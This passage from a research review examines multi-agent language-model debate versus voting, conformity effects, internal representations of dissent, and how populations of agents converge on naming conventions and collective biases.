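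The theorem is about each agent's belief and doesn't directly cover a vote held after the debate. In this example, such a vote would be right with probability 0.642, slightly less than a vote without debate. This is because after the debate the agents share a belief shaped by the same three answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together. If each agent started at 0.4 instead, the vote would be right with probability 0.352 before the debate and 0.358 after it. In this model, debate slightly reduces the gain in accuracy when voting helps and the loss when voting hurts.

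The model gives every answer the same weight, whatever reasoning accompanies it. It therefore leaves out the main reason for holding a debate, which is that good arguments should persuade more than bad ones. The theorem is best read as describing agents that only count how many agents gave each answer.

It also requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. This holds when identical agents all read one another. It can fail when each agent reads only its neighbours in a line or ring, or when the agents differ. An agent's expected belief can then move in either direction, so debate doesn't necessarily help.

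Real agents follow the theorem only roughly. Over five rounds, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B agents stayed at 80% on medical questions but fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. Llama 3.1 8B agents improved from 63% to 70% on arithmetic between the first two rounds.

### Debate compared with voting

Choi and colleagues compared two-round debates among five agents with a vote among five agents on seven tasks. Qwen averaged 73.8% with debate and 76.9% with voting, while Llama averaged 69.3% with debate and 72.4% with voting. Qwen's whole gap came from 100 arithmetic questions, on which voting scored 99% and debate 76%. Without arithmetic, Qwen did about equally well with either method, while Llama still averaged about 2.5 points higher with voting.

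The way a program extracts the agents' answers can change whether debate or voting scores higher. Du and colleagues reported that debate beat voting, and with their extraction method, Qwen also scored higher on school maths problems with debate (75.3%) than with voting (67.0%). When Choi and colleagues made the agents write their final answers in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%.

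A debate also uses more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, than a vote among the same number of agents, because the agents answer several times and read one another's text. In *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated general-knowledge and reasoning questions for three rounds and scored 56.7%. Each debate used as many tokens as about 22 independent answers, while a vote among only 16 answers scored 58.1%. The difference could be chance, but the data make it unlikely that debate beat voting by more than 3.5 points when both used the same number of tokens. After debating, all five agents gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently.

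The same paper re-examined nine published studies. Of 123 comparisons in which communicating agents beat a single attempt, 53 showed no advantage over a vote. Across all comparisons with a vote or a matched budget, the communicating agents scored 4.2 points lower on average. But six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average may not represent the wider literature.

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three agents debated for three rounds and beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three tasks. Compared with a vote among nine independent answers, which used the same budget, debate did no better on two of these tasks and scored 2.3 points lower on the third. Yet the debaters corrected more errors than they introduced, which the constant-expectation theorem doesn't predict. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. Teams of different models overturned 63.7%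 of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of one model.

Part of the benefit of criticism may come from getting another try. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared agents that debated with agents that revised their own answers alone for the same number of rounds. On a set of difficult exam questions, the isolated agents did at least as well as the debaters with all three models. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. With a fixed token budget, an agent that reads other answers has fewer tokens left for reasoning, so voting does at least as well unless those answers raise the best accuracy the agent can reach.

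*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. At comparable estimated computing time, debate scored 70.0% and voting 68.7%. Mixture-of-agents, in which successive layers of models combine the previous layer's answers, scored 71.4%. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so debate's 1.3-point lead over voting could be due to chance. The study also compared the best setting of each method, which favours debate and mixture-of-agents because they have more settings to vary.

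The larger model may also be better at judging other answers. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with the 8B model, mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points lower than voting on questions from the same benchmark, given equal resources. Current models are far stronger than either of these models, so these comparisons can't show how well the best current ones would judge one another's arguments.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate did slightly better than voting on average, but this small difference hid many wins and losses on individual questions that cancelled out. Debate would be more useful if a program could predict which questions it would help with. The paper's method, which used three independent answers, could identify questions on which debate was safe but not those on which it was useful.

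On questions of opinion, even hostile criticism rarely changed an agent's choice. Qian had groups of two or three agents, including some running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, discuss 50 political and social questions. Agents reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly, depending on the group, and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. But in every group, agents ended with the option they had started with in more than 90% of comparisons.

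### When agents have different information

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent sees the same evidence, exchanging messages can't add information about the right answer, but notes that a limited model may still benefit from the extra computation. *Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither voting nor debate can be more informative than all the agents' private information combined.

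When agents hold different pieces of evidence, debate can in principle do far better than voting. Suppose three agents each see one coin toss and must say whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing one result, or even two, gives no information about the answer, so each agent can only guess, and their vote is right half the time. If they share their results, they all know the answer.

Language models often fail to share information they have. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five agents the same four facts, which favoured a wrong option, and gave each agent two of six further facts, which favoured the right one. The table shows how often each method led to the right choice among four options.

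| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| One call with all the facts | 92.5% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| Debate with messages taken from other questions | 24.8% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
| Vote at about the same cost as debate | 1.0% |

Debate did much better than voting but worse than guessing. All the agents shared every private fact they had on only 6% of the questions. An agent almost never abandoned the wrong option when its four partners all named it too. The debate with irrelevant messages probably scored higher because those messages didn't reinforce the wrong choice. Wan and colleagues similarly found that groups lost facts as they talked.

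Debate seems to help more when the agents reliably bring in outside evidence. Qian cites work by Kenton and colleagues in which debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. When the answer was in the article, debate gave better results than asking the judge directly, but results on other kinds of task were mixed.

Debaters can also get information from memory. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) gave them a memory of past experience and estimates of confidence. With three agents debating over three rounds, this system did better on average than a vote among nine answers for all three models tested. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the memory and how much from the debate.

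### When an agent can check an answer or see a score

A check can make right answers more likely to survive than wrong ones. Let a be the probability that a wrong agent becomes right in one round, and b the probability that a right agent becomes wrong. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's model, which treats both as constant, average accuracy p changes each round by

(1 − p)a − pb

and moves toward a / (a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, accuracy moves toward 0.75. A group that starts at 0.6 rises to 0.66 after one round, but a group that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.84. The same debate can therefore help weak agents and harm strong ones. If a check blocks every change from right to wrong, b is zero and accuracy moves toward 1.

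Choi and colleagues tested this ideal case by locking in an agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 70.8% in an ordinary debate. The method requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it shows only how much a perfect check could add. As a practical substitute, the researchers told agents to keep any answer that matched the majority. This raised the average to 75.2%, still below the 76.9% of a simple vote.

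Real checks include running a program to see whether it works. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi added such a check to debates about 80 Python problems, accuracy was 8.7 points higher than with irrelevant messages, but the uncertainty range for the difference included zero. Language models are less reliable checkers than programs because agents sometimes approve each other's faulty work.

In a strategic game, the score can play a similar role. A critic that sees a failed negotiation or a lost game learns something about the player's strategy that the player couldn't have learned by rereading the rules. This could explain why the playbook from self-play helped in Werewolves and the one from the rules alone did harm. But the lessons were specific to the game. When He and colleagues gave models a playbook based only on the other two games, the average rating fell by 13 points for GPT-5-mini, which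 could be chance, and by 45 for Qwen3-32B.

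## Why do agents that discuss a question end up agreeing?

Agents in a debate usually agree more at the end than at the start, even when their answers are no more accurate. This can happen for four reasons. An agent may read a good argument and accept it. It may conform, adopting an answer because most of the others gave it. Agents that run on the same model may share an error and settle on it. Finally, a model often gives different answers when asked the same question twice, so some agents would have changed theirs without reading the others' answers.

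A unanimous vote looks the same in all four cases, so researchers need control conditions to tell the causes apart. Almost all the controlled experiments use questions with known answers or opinion surveys, not strategic games.

### Changes that need no discussion

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions alone. The agents disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each agent then answered those questions again under three separate conditions, always starting from its first answer. In one it reconsidered alone, in another it read the other agents' answers, and in the third it read their answers and their reasoning.

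There were 5,200 cases, each with one agent and one question. In 37% of them, the agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. It kept its answer in the other 3,277 cases, but in 29.3% of those it switched to another agent's answer after seeing only the others' answers. Hao and colleagues count only these switches as strict conformity. In another 487 cases, the agent kept its answer until it saw the others' reasoning and then adopted one of their answers.

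Agents that saw the others' answers changed their own in 46.9% of cases, but in more than half of those cases they also changed their answers when alone. Conformity would have looked much more common without the solitary condition.

Some of the 29.3% may still be due to chance, because each agent reconsidered alone only once. An agent that kept its answer that time might have changed it on another try, and its new answer would often have matched a peer's because the peers were copies of the same model.

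The changes went in every direction:

| What came before the change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing the others' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Seeing their reasoning as well | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Reading one another's reasoning changed some agents' answers, but about as often from right to wrong as from wrong to right. A majority vote was right on 77.35% of all questions whether agents had read one another's reasoning or reconsidered alone. Reading the reasoning used 57% more tokens.

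In a further test, Hao and colleagues had a single peer give a wrong answer and varied the text that accompanied it. They used cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 87% of the time when it came with a plausible argument, and 78% of the time when it came with irrelevant text that resembled reasoning. The figures were 37% and 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 54% and 36% for Qwen3-Plus. The arguments were longer than the irrelevant text, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the content of an argument probably affects these models, even when its conclusion is false.

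A second look can also produce agreement among different models. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven companies judge whether short programs were correct, then judge them again under several conditions. The table shows how often all seven gave the same verdict on 280 programs.

| What the judges saw before the second verdict | Unanimous |
|---|---|
| (First verdicts, for comparison) | 43.2% |
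| Nothing new, only a request to look again | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| The other judges' real verdicts | 89.6% |
| Their real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9% |

Having judges look at the question again without debating it produced about 80% of the increase that came from a full round of debate. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that most of an apparent effect of conversation occurred without a partner. Reading the other judges' reasoning added only 4.3 points to the effect of seeing their verdicts alone.

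Shu also found that 89.5% of the changes judges made after seeing random verdicts went toward the majority shown, and takes this as a sign that the judges follow whatever they see. The evidence is weaker than it looks because each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", so about 99% of the majorities judges saw were for "correct". A judge that switched to "correct" for any other reason would also have counted as following the majority.

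The figures probably describe the easier programs too. Shu had to drop more than half of the original 600 programs because at least one judge gave an unreadable reply for each, and the judges had disagreed much more about the dropped programs than about the rest.

### Why similar agents settle on the majority view

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, give a mathematical argument for why similar debaters converge. They assume that a model first infers the idea behind a question and then answers according to that idea. When it reads the answers of n agents, its belief in each possible idea becomes proportional to

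belief before reading the answers × P(answer 1 | idea) × … × P(answer n | idea)

Each answer an agent sees multiplies the odds it assigns to an idea, so repeated answers quickly outweigh its own initial view. Suppose an agent considers idea A four times as likely as idea B, and each answer in favour of B is twice as probable if B is right as it is if A is right. Two such answers cancel the agent's preference for A. Three make B twice as likely as A, and seven make it 32 times as likely.

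This reasoning requires the seven answers to be independent evidence. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so seven matching answers may contain little more information than one. Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round of discussion changes the leading idea approaches zero, and that the group's expected accuracy falls as more of its members share a misconception. Different models can also share misconceptions because their training data overlap.

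The result about growing groups is a limit, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is among five agents. To check the prediction, Estornell and Liu showed four older models 11 answers and varied how many of those answers matched a randomly chosen target. The more often the target appeared, the more often the models repeated it.

Agents can come to agree without becoming more accurate on average, so their agreement is consistent with the theorem of Choi and colleagues, in which debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* uses models from physics to predict that a group develops a collective bias once conformity passes a threshold. That threshold depends on the language models' initial bias and the randomness of the debate.

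Agents that start with different answers can still end up agreeing. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used agents to recreate 100 human group discussions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started with the answer that one human participant had given before the discussion. The agents reached full consensus about 34 percentage points more often than the matching human groups, and about 44 points more often when the model used its reasoning mode.

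About a fifth of the people never posted, whereas the agents almost always did, but the gap barely changed when Shao corrected for this. When Shao changed the puzzle so that the models couldn't recall its well-known solution, the groups in reasoning mode agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers. The agents didn't begin with a shared answer, so they must have come to agree through conformity, reconsidering the puzzle, or a bias in the model they shared.

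### Giving in to a unanimous majority

In the classic test of conformity, the psychologist Solomon Asch placed a participant among actors who all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors on about 32% of those trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) compares language models against that figure.

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) ran a similar test on four small or medium-sized open models and examined what happened inside the models. Each question takes two steps. To name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia, a model has to work out that the country is Spain and then recall that its capital is Madrid. The agent first answers alone. Three scripted peers then give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answers again. Nobody mentions Spain, the premise behind the right answer.

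Ni and Zou kept only the questions the agent had initially answered correctly. They also repeated the test, replacing the agent's earlier answer with "(answer submitted)". The last two columns of the table show how strongly agents that gave in still represented the original premise.

| Model | Gave in | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Premise score | Premise score, earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
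| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The smaller Qwen model's resistance depended almost entirely on seeing its own earlier answer, whereas Llama gave in less often when it couldn't see what it had said. For these models, whether a debate program shows agents their previous answers could matter as much as which model it uses.

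### What the internal measurement can show

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. Ni and Zou used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which ranks words by how strongly a state disposes the model to say them. They applied it just before the agent gave its second answer and checked whether the original premise ("Spain") was among the top 100 entries in a vocabulary of at least 128,000. Their score is how often the original premise made the top 100 minus how often an unrelated premise of the same kind did, so a score of 0.85 means a difference of 85 percentage points.

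Ni and Zou use the term "silent dissenters" for agents that gave in to the majority but still represented the original premise. These agents didn't necessarily believe the right answer in secret, because agents that had never answered before their peers spoke also represented the premise. A model may work out the premise again from the question while it prepares to repeat the majority's answer.

A low score doesn't show that an agent was persuaded, either. In one control, a coordinator ordered agents to repeat a wrong answer whatever they believed. Nearly all complied, and three of the four models then scored 0.04 or less. The scores also depend on the cutoff. With the top 10 words instead of the top 100, the smaller Qwen model scored 0.12 and the others scored zero.

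Ni and Zou also tested whether the premise could still affect the answer. They took agents that had given in and pushed their internal state toward the premise. In the smaller Qwen model, this made the original answer the most likely one 41% of the time, compared with 8% when they pushed toward an unrelated premise. The effect was weaker in the larger Qwen model, at 19% compared with 9%, and absent in the other two models. So the evidence that these agents had an intact line of reasoning toward the right answer is good for the smaller Qwen model, weaker for the larger one, and missing for the other two.

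Reading these internal states didn't generally improve group decisions. When three copies of a model debated freely, a vote based on their internal states was no more accurate than a vote on their stated answers after the first round of discussion.

### Agents that argue without changing their answers

Qian's debates about political and social questions seem to contradict these results, because hardly any agents changed their answers. Qian measured agreement in five ways:

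| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| How far agents said they agreed with the last speaker | Strong agreement in 71–96% of replies under friendly instructions and 10–19% under hostile ones |
| How far their text agreed, as judged by another model | Same rating as the agent's own in 82–92% of replies |
| Whether they changed their option from one turn to the next | 4.1–5.2% of comparisons |
| How probable their current option was | Rose from 92.1% to 95.5% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 96.3% to 96.9% for Inkling |
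| Whether their last option matched their first | 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

Agents report how much they agree with the other speaker's message, not with the survey question, so their reported agreement can change while their opinions stay the same. In one debate, both agents completely disagreed with the statement that university matters more for boys than for girls. Under hostile instructions, they argued about whether university is a right and whether it suits everyone, but neither changed its chosen option. Criticism can also weaken an agent's support for its own reasons. Qian found that Qwen3.8-27B rated its own earlier statement 5.81 out of 7 on average after it received a disagreeing reply and objected to it, compared with 6.74 after neutral filler.

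Ni and Zou's agents gave in much more often than Qian's because they faced more disagreement. They heard from three peers who all gave the same wrong answer, while Qian's agents heard from one speaker at a time, who often already agreed with them. When Ni and Zou used a single scripted peer instead, agents gave in at most 10% of the time. If we count only the turns that followed a disagreeing reply, Qian's agents changed their option roughly 12% to 25% of the time, depending on the mix of models.

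Peers that debate freely also seldom all agree against an agent, as scripted peers always do. In Ni and Zou's free debates, Llama switched from a right answer to a peer's wrong one on a question it knew in only 29 cases, and the other three models did so in 6, 3 and 2.

Whether the question is about a fact or an opinion probably matters as well. If three others name a different capital, that is some evidence that you have made a mistake, which you don't get from three others holding a different opinion about university education. No experiment has yet given the same models both kinds of question under the same pressure, so the size of this effect is unknown.

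Finally, Qian's agents could see their own earlier answers. Before it had stated an answer, Qwen3.8-27B assigned an average probability of 45.9% to the option it would choose. Once its answer was in the prompt, the average was 93.0%. That fits *Silent Dissent*, where the smaller Qwen model rarely gave in while its own answer was visible.

Agents in Qian's debates did sometimes persuade each other. When an agent strongly agreed with a reply that had challenged it, it always changed its option if the two models came from the same family, and did so 55% of the time if they didn't. Each group contained only 16 to 20 turns. One agent switched because its partner pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the agent had not considered.

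### Do mixed teams and assigned dissenters help?

Teams of different models have had disappointing results in debates, although they should do better than copies of one model if the copies share errors. Shu's seven judges came from seven companies and still became almost unanimous after one round. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) notes that most debate studies have used a single model or models of similar ability.

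Estornell and Liu compared three teams that each mixed two models with teams made up of copies of one model, on four tasks. In all 12 comparisons, the mixed team scored lower than the better of the two single-model teams, although some differences were tiny. A team of three copies of GPT-3.5 and three of Llama 3 got 76% of arithmetic problems right, while six copies of GPT-3.5 got 88%. Adding a weaker model makes a team's errors more varied but also more frequent. *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, however, found that mixed teams overturned more wrong majorities, so diversity can help when the other models are good enough to have the right answer.

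Telling one agent to disagree changes what agents say more than what they choose. Qian privately told one agent in each pair to oppose its partner's central conclusion. The partner then disagreed in 76% of its replies, compared with about 26% in the original debates. But it switched options in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) also found less convergence when both agents had contrarian roles and the moderator was neutral. But the contrarians ran on a different model from the other debaters, so the role may not be the cause. Reza measured agreement by how similar the final texts were, and two texts about the same topic can be very similar while taking opposite sides.

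Telling agents to think independently has a related drawback. Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were most likely to adopt another's answer and gave them that instruction. The instructed agents adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and accuracy didn't measurably improve. The instruction did raise accuracy by about 15 points in a high-risk group, but the researchers had selected that group using the correct answers, which wouldn't be available in a real debate.

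### Hiding identities and limiting who reads whom

*LLMs Trust Their Own* argues that conformity depends on whose answers a model reads. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) tests whether agents follow a speaker because others have endorsed that speaker before. Hiding the speakers' identities would remove both cues, so it should reduce conformity if agents defer to particular speakers.

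The repeated answer itself seems to matter more than who gave it. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) kept a repeated wrong answer in the prompt but removed any mention of who had given it, and most of the apparent conformity remained. Shu's judges were also anonymous and still converged, but the study had no version with named judges, so we can't tell whether anonymity slowed the convergence.

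Another approach is to control which answers each agent reads. When Estornell and Liu kept only the five most different of 11 answers, models repeated the majority answer less often. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a program that compares the agents' conclusions and reasoning after each round, then selects which peers each agent will read next. A second trained component adjusts how random each agent's next answer is. Training rewarded both components when the final answer was correct.

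With Qwen3-8B, these regulated debates averaged 72.3% accuracy on four sets of maths problems, compared with 65.3% for ordinary debate and 65.2% for a simple vote. On four other sets of questions, they averaged 73.7%, compared with 65.5% for debate and 68.2% for voting. They used about a third as many tokens as ordinary debate but more than twice as many as voting. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they scored 62.6% on maths, compared with 49.3% for ordinary debate.

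These gains are the largest of any remedy discussed here, but Wu and colleagues measured accuracy, not how often agents conformed. The selector is given information about how similar the answers are but not about which are right, so it may have learned patterns that help on exam questions and fail elsewhere. Removing the selector hurt results more than removing any other component, which suggests that limiting what agents read was an important part of the gain.

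An outside check is most useful before the agents talk. Shu followed judges' verdicts on 291 programs through three rounds of debate. At first, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, but at least one judge dissented on 16 of those, which could have warned a user to look more closely. After three rounds, the majority was still wrong about 22, and no judge dissented on any of them. Shu also tried replacing one judge's vote with the result of a partial software test. Before the debate, this corrected the majority's verdict on two programs. After the debate, it changed no verdicts, because one vote can't overturn a majority of six or seven.

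### Agreement in strategic games

None of these remedies has had a comparable test in a strategic game. Agents in a game may have opposing goals, so a false statement can be a lie instead of an error, and an agent may join the majority to avoid suspicion. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) studies persuasion and compliance in Werewolf, where two of the eight players secretly work against the rest.

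The Werewolf games that He and colleagues ran show that discussion doesn't always lead a group to the wrong answer. GPT-5-mini's villagers voted for a werewolf 73% of the time on the first day and 86% on the second. For Gemma3-4B, the smallest model, the rate fell from 42% to 16%, although the second figure comes from only 25 votes. By the second day, players had also seen a round of votes and its result, and some games had already ended, so these changes can't be attributed to discussion alone.

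Werewolves running on Gemma3-4B voted against their own partner 23% of the time, while those running on GPT-5-mini never did. A werewolf might do this because it is conforming to the group, has lost track of its role or is trying to look innocent, and the vote alone doesn't show which. Researchers could narrow down the cause by asking each player to vote privately before and after the discussion, and by having some players vote twice with no discussion in between.

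Sometimes the agents may not really be discussing the question. When Lamparth and colleagues had a single model write the whole conversation, each simulated adviser spoke almost exactly once, and the first action GPT-3.5 chose was nearly always to hold fire unless fired upon. This led the researchers to suspect that the model had in effect chosen its actions beforehand and written the dialogue to match.

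## What do large populations of agents converge on?

In a large population, an agent may meet only one other at a time, so a word or an opinion must spread from pair to pair, whereas in most debates a handful of agents read one another's answers. Researchers study this process with the naming game, in which no word is better than any other. If a whole population settles on one word, the cause must be the agents themselves, their meetings or chance.

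### How the naming game works

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the game mostly with populations of 24 agents, all copies of one model. Each meeting has four steps:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent reads the rules, the available names in random order, and a record of its last five meetings, including what both sides said and how many points it earned.
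3. Both agents choose a name at the same time. If the names match, each agent gains 100 points. If not, each loses 50.
4. The program adds the result to both agents' memories and drops anything older than five meetings.

The prompt never mentions a population, and agents score only by matching their current partner.

Ashery and colleagues measured how Llama 3.1 70B chooses between two names, Q and M, in its first three meetings. After a match, an agent repeats its name about 99% of the time. After a failure, it nearly always switches to its partner's name. The table shows how four agents would choose based on these measurements. In each of the first two rounds, A meets B and C meets D.

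| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: says | M | M | Q | M |
| Round 2: chance of saying M | 99% | 99% | 95% | 0.5% |
| Round 2: says | M | M | M | Q |
| Round 3: chance of saying M | 99.9% | 99.9% | 55% | 85% |

Agents C and D both switched after their first failure, so they failed again. In round 3, the probability that they both say M is 0.47 and the probability that they both say Q is 0.07, so M will probably spread. This is due partly to M's early lead and partly to the model's own bias toward M, since C and D would favor M whatever A and B were saying.

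The minimal naming game, an older model that Baronchelli and colleagues published in 2006, shows the effect of a lead by itself. One agent says a word it knows. If the listener also knows the word, both forget all their other words. If not, the listener adds the word to its list.

Suppose there are two words, and let x be the share of agents that know only M, y the share that know only Q, and z the share that know both. Most kinds of meeting favour neither word on average. The exception is when an agent with one word speaks to an agent with both, because the listener then drops the other word. M gains an agent this way with probability xz, and Q does so with probability yz. On average, each meeting therefore changes M's lead by

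xz − yz = z(x − y)

agents. The bigger the lead, the faster it grows. In a population of 100 where 50 agents know only M, 30 know only Q and 20 know both, M's lead of 20 grows at a rate of about 4 agents per hundred meetings.

### Conventions that nobody planned

The populations of agents that Ashery and colleagues tested each came to agree on one of ten letters, without a leader or shared plan. Populations using three of the four models agreed within 15 rounds, and those using Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters.

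Populations settled on some letters much more often than others. When the full alphabet was available, they always chose A, which individual agents already preferred. Individual Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents showed no significant preference among the ten letters in the main experiment, which excluded A, but their populations still favoured particular letters, an effect called collective bias.

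In the two-name game, the bias toward M comes from how agents respond to earlier failures. Llama 3.1 agents said M in 50.8% of 10,000 first choices, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. By the third meeting, they said M 56.3% of the time. An agent that had said M and then Q, and failed both times, chose M next with probability 0.85, while an agent that had said Q and then M, and failed both times, chose Q next with probability 0.45. These probabilities would be equal if the model treated the two names alike.

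These agents are "individually unbiased" only in that they have no measurable preference when their memory is empty. Each agent also responds unevenly to past failures, which researchers can measure by giving a single agent an invented history. Interaction between agents produces the histories that trigger this uneven response, and repeats its effect until the population converges on one name.

### How many agents can overturn a convention?

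To test how stable a convention is, Ashery and colleagues started with populations that had already settled on a name and introduced a committed minority of agents that always said the other name. Everyone else switched if the minority was large enough. Otherwise, the population ended up in a mixed state.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn an established name ranged from 2% of the population for Llama 3 70B to 67% for Llama 2. Laboratory experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%. Overturning a name that populations tended to choose on their own took more committed agents than overturning its rival. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favored name without any committed agents.

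The two extremes are not strictly comparable. The Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings instead of five and played in populations of 48, so 2% is about one agent. The other models also had to switch within 30 rounds, while Llama 3 had a different time limit. The safest conclusion is that the threshold depends heavily on the model and the name, so the human figure is a poor guide.

### Amplified, created and reversed preferences

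*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to populations of very different sizes. Asking a language model for every move would have been too expensive, so the researchers first made a table of the probability that each model would say each word, given each possible memory. With two words and room for five meetings, an agent can have 1,365 different memories, including the empty one. Simulated agents then drew their words from this table. The results closely matched those of games in which the models themselves chose every word.

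They did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, using eleven pairs of words with social meanings. In populations of 24, they found three ways in which a group can differ from its members:

- **Amplification.** Agents that initially leaned toward "Mexican" over "American" reached consensus on "Mexican" more often than the initial lean alone would suggest.
- **Creation.** Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" settled more often on "African".
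- **Reversal.** Agents that initially favoured "straight" over "gay" settled more often on "gay".

Populations of different models could also start with similar preferences and converge on opposite outcomes. All four models started with nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but Phi and QwQ populations converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his".

The minimal naming game predicts only amplification. In the version in the paper's 2025 preprint, an agent that knows both words says one of them with a fixed probability, regardless of its history. A language model's preference changes with its history, which makes creation and reversal possible.

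Flint and colleagues call these differences collective misalignment, meaning a departure from the agents' own initial preferences, not from human values. Neither word in a pair is the right answer, and a reversal could just as well undo a harmful preference as produce one.

### The size at which the outcome becomes certain

Larger populations were more predictable. The table shows how often GPT-4o populations that reached consensus chose "African" over "White".

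| Agents | Chose "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

This happens because chance imbalances are proportionally smaller in larger populations, just as they are over more coin tosses. If every agent makes its first choice at random, the split typically differs from even by about 10 percentage points with 24 agents but only half a point with 10,000. An early lead that arises by chance can therefore outweigh the model's tendency to favour one word in a small population, but in a large one the tendency decides the outcome.

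Above a threshold population size, all simulations with the same model and word pair that reached consensus settled on the same word. The threshold was 2 agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". Size can also change the direction of the result. For example, Llama populations reversed their initial preference for "straight" only when they had six or more agents.

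To predict what very large populations do, Flint and colleagues replaced random meetings with their average effect, an approach called mean-field theory. Let xₖ be the share of agents with memory k, and let Pₖ(i, j) be the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

The first term counts agents leaving memory k, and the sum counts agents arriving at it. When the two balance for every memory, the population stops changing. This happens when every agent remembers the same single word. The researchers then calculated whether a small disturbance to such a consensus would fade or grow.

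For most pairs, consensus on the favoured word was stable. For some of these, consensus on the other word was stable too, but the favoured word wins because a population with empty memories starts in a state that leads to it. That outcome is therefore certain only when memories start empty, and a large population that already shared the other word could keep using it. For Llama choosing between "less" and "more", neither consensus was stable, and large populations stayed mixed.

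These results apply to populations of identical models choosing between two words, where any agent can meet any other. Populations of different models could behave differently, especially since the four models here often favoured opposite words. When the researchers had agents give short reasons for their choices, collective bias still appeared and still grew with population size, but they have not fully tested whether reversal also occurs in this setup.

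### When every agent sees the whole population

Larger populations can also find it harder to agree. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), one agent at a time saw what all the others had chosen and then chose again between two arbitrary options. Agents had no memory and no reward for matching. Beyond a critical size, the group became practically unable to agree. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reports limits of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested.

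GPT-4o could agree in groups of 1,000 in the naming game but only in groups of about 80 here. The naming game rewards matching and gives agents a memory, so either feature could explain the difference.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added opinions that the agents do have preferences about. Let m be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, so that m is 0 at an even split and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

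P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

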